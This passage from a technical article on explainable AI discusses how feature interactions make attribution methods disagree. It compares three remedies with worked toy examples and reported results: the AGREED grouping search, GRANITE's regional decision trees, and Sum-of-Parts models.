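Laberge and Ahmad's algorithm searches for a grouping somewhere between these extremes. It is called AGREED, for Adaptive Grouping to REduce Explanation Disagreements. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, it minimises the squared difference between two scores for each group: the effect of adding the group to a masked input and the effect of removing it from the complete one. For one prediction with a fixed baseline, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

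$$L = \sum_i \big(\Delta(G_i) - v(G_i)\big)^2.$$

The removal effect $\Delta(G_i)$ differs from $v(G_i)$ by the sum of the interactions that involve inputs both inside and outside the group. In the toy model this sum is 6 for every group unless all inputs are in one group, so the loss is 108 for three groups, 72 for two and 0 for one.

Paper Notes lists three properties that Laberge and Ahmad require of a loss:

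- It is zero if no interaction crosses a border.
- It stays the same when a group that interacts with no other group joins one.
- If the inputs are independent and the loss averages over the data, it never rises when groups merge.

These rule out some natural choices. Comparing each group's Shapley value with its score alone gives a loss of 12 for the toy model's separate inputs and 18 after one merge, so a search for lower loss could stop before merging anything. Correlation also fails, because each input's score alone differs from its occlusion score by exactly 6, which makes the correlation 1 before any merging.

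The search then proceeds greedily:

1. Start with the smallest units, which are single inputs in a table or small square patches in an image.
2. Calculate each group's squared difference, and pick the group where it is largest.
3. Estimate how strongly that group interacts with each candidate partner, and merge it with the strongest.
4. Update the scores and repeat until the loss falls below a chosen threshold or the number of groups reaches a chosen minimum.

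The model $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ shows why the choice of partner matters. With all inputs present, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, so the loss is 6. AGREED picks $x_3$ and merges it with $x_1$ or $x_2$, which reduces the loss to 2. Merging $x_1$ with $x_2$ would raise it to 8. The third property allows this rise because it concerns averages over independent data, not a single prediction.

Single predictions have another weakness, since positive and negative interactions can cancel before the loss squares them. Take

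$$v = 2x_1x_2x_3 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3.$$

Adding any one input to the masked example does not change the output, and neither does removing any one from the complete example. The loss is therefore zero and the search stops immediately, even though the inputs interact and the Shapley value gives each of them $-1/3$. Averaging over many examples makes such a coincidence less likely, but the image version of AGREED works on one image at a time.

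### Results on tables and images

AGREED recovered the correct grouping on artificial tables with known groups, as did two of the three other methods compared. Laberge and Ahmad then used a marketing dataset and two kinds of tree-based model, estimating the scores from 50 to 1,000 samples. Disagreement fell overall as groups merged, including between pairs of methods that the search had not used, such as SHAP and partial dependence. Partial dependence averages the model's output with one group held fixed. Three faithfulness metrics also moved towards zero error.

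That last pair is the more informative result, because a search should reduce the loss it minimises. The fall in disagreement with SHAP suggests that AGREED removed interactions rather than just finding a grouping that suited its own two scores. The effect was stronger for a model built mostly from single inputs and pairs than for one built from deep trees, whose interactions involve more inputs and are harder to fit inside small groups.

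In their image experiments, Laberge and Ahmad applied the classifiers VGG16, ResNet18 and ConvNext to MiniImageNet, a collection of small photographs. AGREED merged only neighbouring patches, so every group stayed connected. At the same average patch size, its groups gave less disagreement than those from a fixed grid or from Quickshift, which divides an image by colour and position. They also gave the lowest infidelity, which is the average squared error in predicting the effect of masking.

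A fair comparison must match the average patch size, because scores agree more easily when groups are larger. But for a given image, the average depends only on the number of patches. An image of 100 units has the same average patch size whether it is cut into ten patches of 10 or into one patch of 91 and nine single units, though the large patch hides most of the interactions. Comparing against random merges with the same patch sizes would show how much of the agreement comes from placing the borders well.

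Searching for groups takes a moderate amount of computation for small problems. For tables, doubling either the number of inputs or the number of samples multiplies the computation by about four. A table needs only one search, since the same groups apply to every row, but each image needs its own.

### GRANITE divides the data instead

Interactions also disappear if the inputs that cause them stop varying. In the toy model, the formula reduces to $2.5x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ and to $-3.5x_1$ everywhere else. Both formulas are additive, so all the rules agree within each region, and $x_1$ keeps its own score. The scores no longer include the influence of $x_2$ and $x_3$, which now only determine which region a case belongs to.

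*GRANITE* finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries splits on every input and keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen explanations. It stops when it reaches a maximum depth or the regions become too small, then undoes splits that achieved little. The masking draws its stand-ins only from the same region, so a score describes a change relative to similar cases. The earlier *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues) also uses a tree to reduce interactions. *GRANITE* treats that method as a special case and adds splits that reduce dependence between inputs.

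The main test used hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten inputs such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. The researchers trained three models and measured how much disagreement remained on test data after up to three levels of splits. The ranges span the results for the three models, and 100% is the disagreement without any split.

| Source of disagreement | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
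|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Interactions, overall importance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Masking rule, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Masking rule, overall importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels can produce eight regions, so a reader has up to eight explanations to study instead of one. Some regions made sense on their own. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, which accounted for much of the disagreement about the hour.

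These figures concern single inputs, but one option in *GRANITE* suits group scores particularly well. It ignores pairwise interactions and removes only larger ones, since only the larger ones cause an additivity gap under the Shapley value. In an artificial example, the model was $x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2$ when $x_3$ was at least zero and $-x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4$ otherwise. Splitting the data once, at $x_3 = 0$, left only pairwise interactions in both regions. One split is also enough for the toy model. Where $x_3 = 1$, it becomes $-3.5x_1 + 6x_1x_2$, the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $-0.5$ and 3, and every group's merged score equals its sum score. The rules still disagree about $x_1$, so a user who chooses this option gets additive group scores but not full agreement between methods.

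The method works best when effects change abruptly. If the inputs of $6x_1x_2x_3$ vary smoothly, no finite number of splits removes the interaction. The scores also take a lot of computation and memory, because the algorithm combines every data point with every other for each input. The bicycle test, with 1,000 points and ten inputs, requires ten million model runs, and memory use grows with the square of the number of points. *GRANITE* reduced interactions and dependence in separate runs. Removing both at once is possible but may require many more regions.

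### Models that add up group contributions

Another approach changes the model so that its prediction is a sum over groups from the start. You and colleagues, whose lower bound on the errors of single-input scores motivated the design, call it Sum-of-Parts. It takes an existing network, the backbone, and leaves it unchanged. A new component, trained with the prediction task, selects up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of its patches or words. The backbone makes a prediction $y_i$ from each group with everything else masked, and another trained component gives the group a weight $c_i$. The output is

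$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, y_i,$$

so the contributions $c_i y_i$ add up to the prediction exactly.

The groups may overlap, so they can keep detail that separate groups lose. You et al. prove that, for a polynomial, the contributions can predict all insertions and deletions without error using at most one group per term. For the toy model, $\{x_1\}$ would contribute $-3.5$ and $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ would contribute 6. These are its two interaction effects, so nothing is lost. But a trained network can have an enormous number of such terms, and 20 groups can represent only some of them.

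Sum-of-Parts reduces accuracy. You et al. compared it with the unmodified backbone and with other models that predict from selected groups, including some they built by keeping only the top 20% of inputs as ranked by an ordinary attribution method.

| Task | Measure | Backbone | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet-S) | error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
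| Maps of cosmic matter (CosmoGrid) | squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Questions about a text (MultiRC) | error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

The error rate on photographs nearly tripled. An explanation of the new model also doesn't explain the backbone, since the two often give different answers. Each prediction requires 20 runs of the backbone, but five would do nearly as well on photographs, because accuracy there stopped improving at about five groups. With two groups, the error rate was six percentage points higher than with five.

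Even when contributions add up to the output by design, a group's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that group. The weights depend on the whole input and always total 1, so removing one group can increase the weight of another. Suppose two groups predict 4 and 2 and have equal weights. The output is 3 and the contributions are 2 and 1. If we remove the first group and all the weight moves to the second, the output falls by only 1, from 3 to 2, although the first group's contribution was 2.

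### Agreement and detail

A single group that holds every input always passes, so a grouping needs a measure of detail as well as a measure of agreement, such as the number of groups and the size of the largest. For AGREED, it makes sense to report the loss after every merge, so that readers can see where further merging stops helping. However, the total loss can fall simply because there are fewer groups to count. When the toy model goes from three groups to two, the loss falls from 108 to 72, but each remaining group's two scores are still 6 apart.

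Overlapping interactions can force the groups to grow. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) studies networks that add up small components, which may share inputs. In one example, one component uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and another uses $x_2$ and $x_3$. If both contain real interactions, all three inputs must be in one group so that no interaction crosses between groups. For the input $(1, 0, 1)$, the components return $-2$ and 3. Changing $x_2$ to 1 turns these into 3 and $-2$, so the output is 1 either way. A single score for the group would not show that $x_2$ has opposite effects on the two components.

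A long chain of such pairs would pull every input into one group. A user who needs only group additivity under the Shapley value would lose detail for no benefit, since pairwise interactions don't break that additivity. Refaeli and colleagues keep the overlapping components and look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the model's decision. They prove that this search is intractable in the worst case even if no component uses more than a fixed number of inputs, so limiting the size of interactions doesn't make every kind of explanation easy to compute.

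Groups can also differ from one case to the next. The toy model needs all three inputs in one group when each equals 1. When $x_3 = 0$, nothing interacts, and $x_1$ gets its own score of $-3.5$. Someone comparing these two cases has a separate score for $x_1$ only in the second. AGREED has this problem with images, and Sum-of-Parts has it with every kind of input. AGREED's groups for tables stay fixed, but they have to include interactions that occur in only some rows.

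Groups on which scores agree may not make sense to people. You and colleagues compared their groups with objects that people had outlined in photographs. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.63, against 0.51 for the best alternative. On text, the overlap with passages that people had marked as relevant was only 0.18, about the same as for groups based on LIME. AGREED requires the patches in an image group to touch, but a connected region can still cover half an animal and some of the fence behind it. Laberge and Ahmad end their slides on the method by asking how to interpret a group's contribution. A plot of the group's joint effect can help for two inputs but becomes hard to draw for more.
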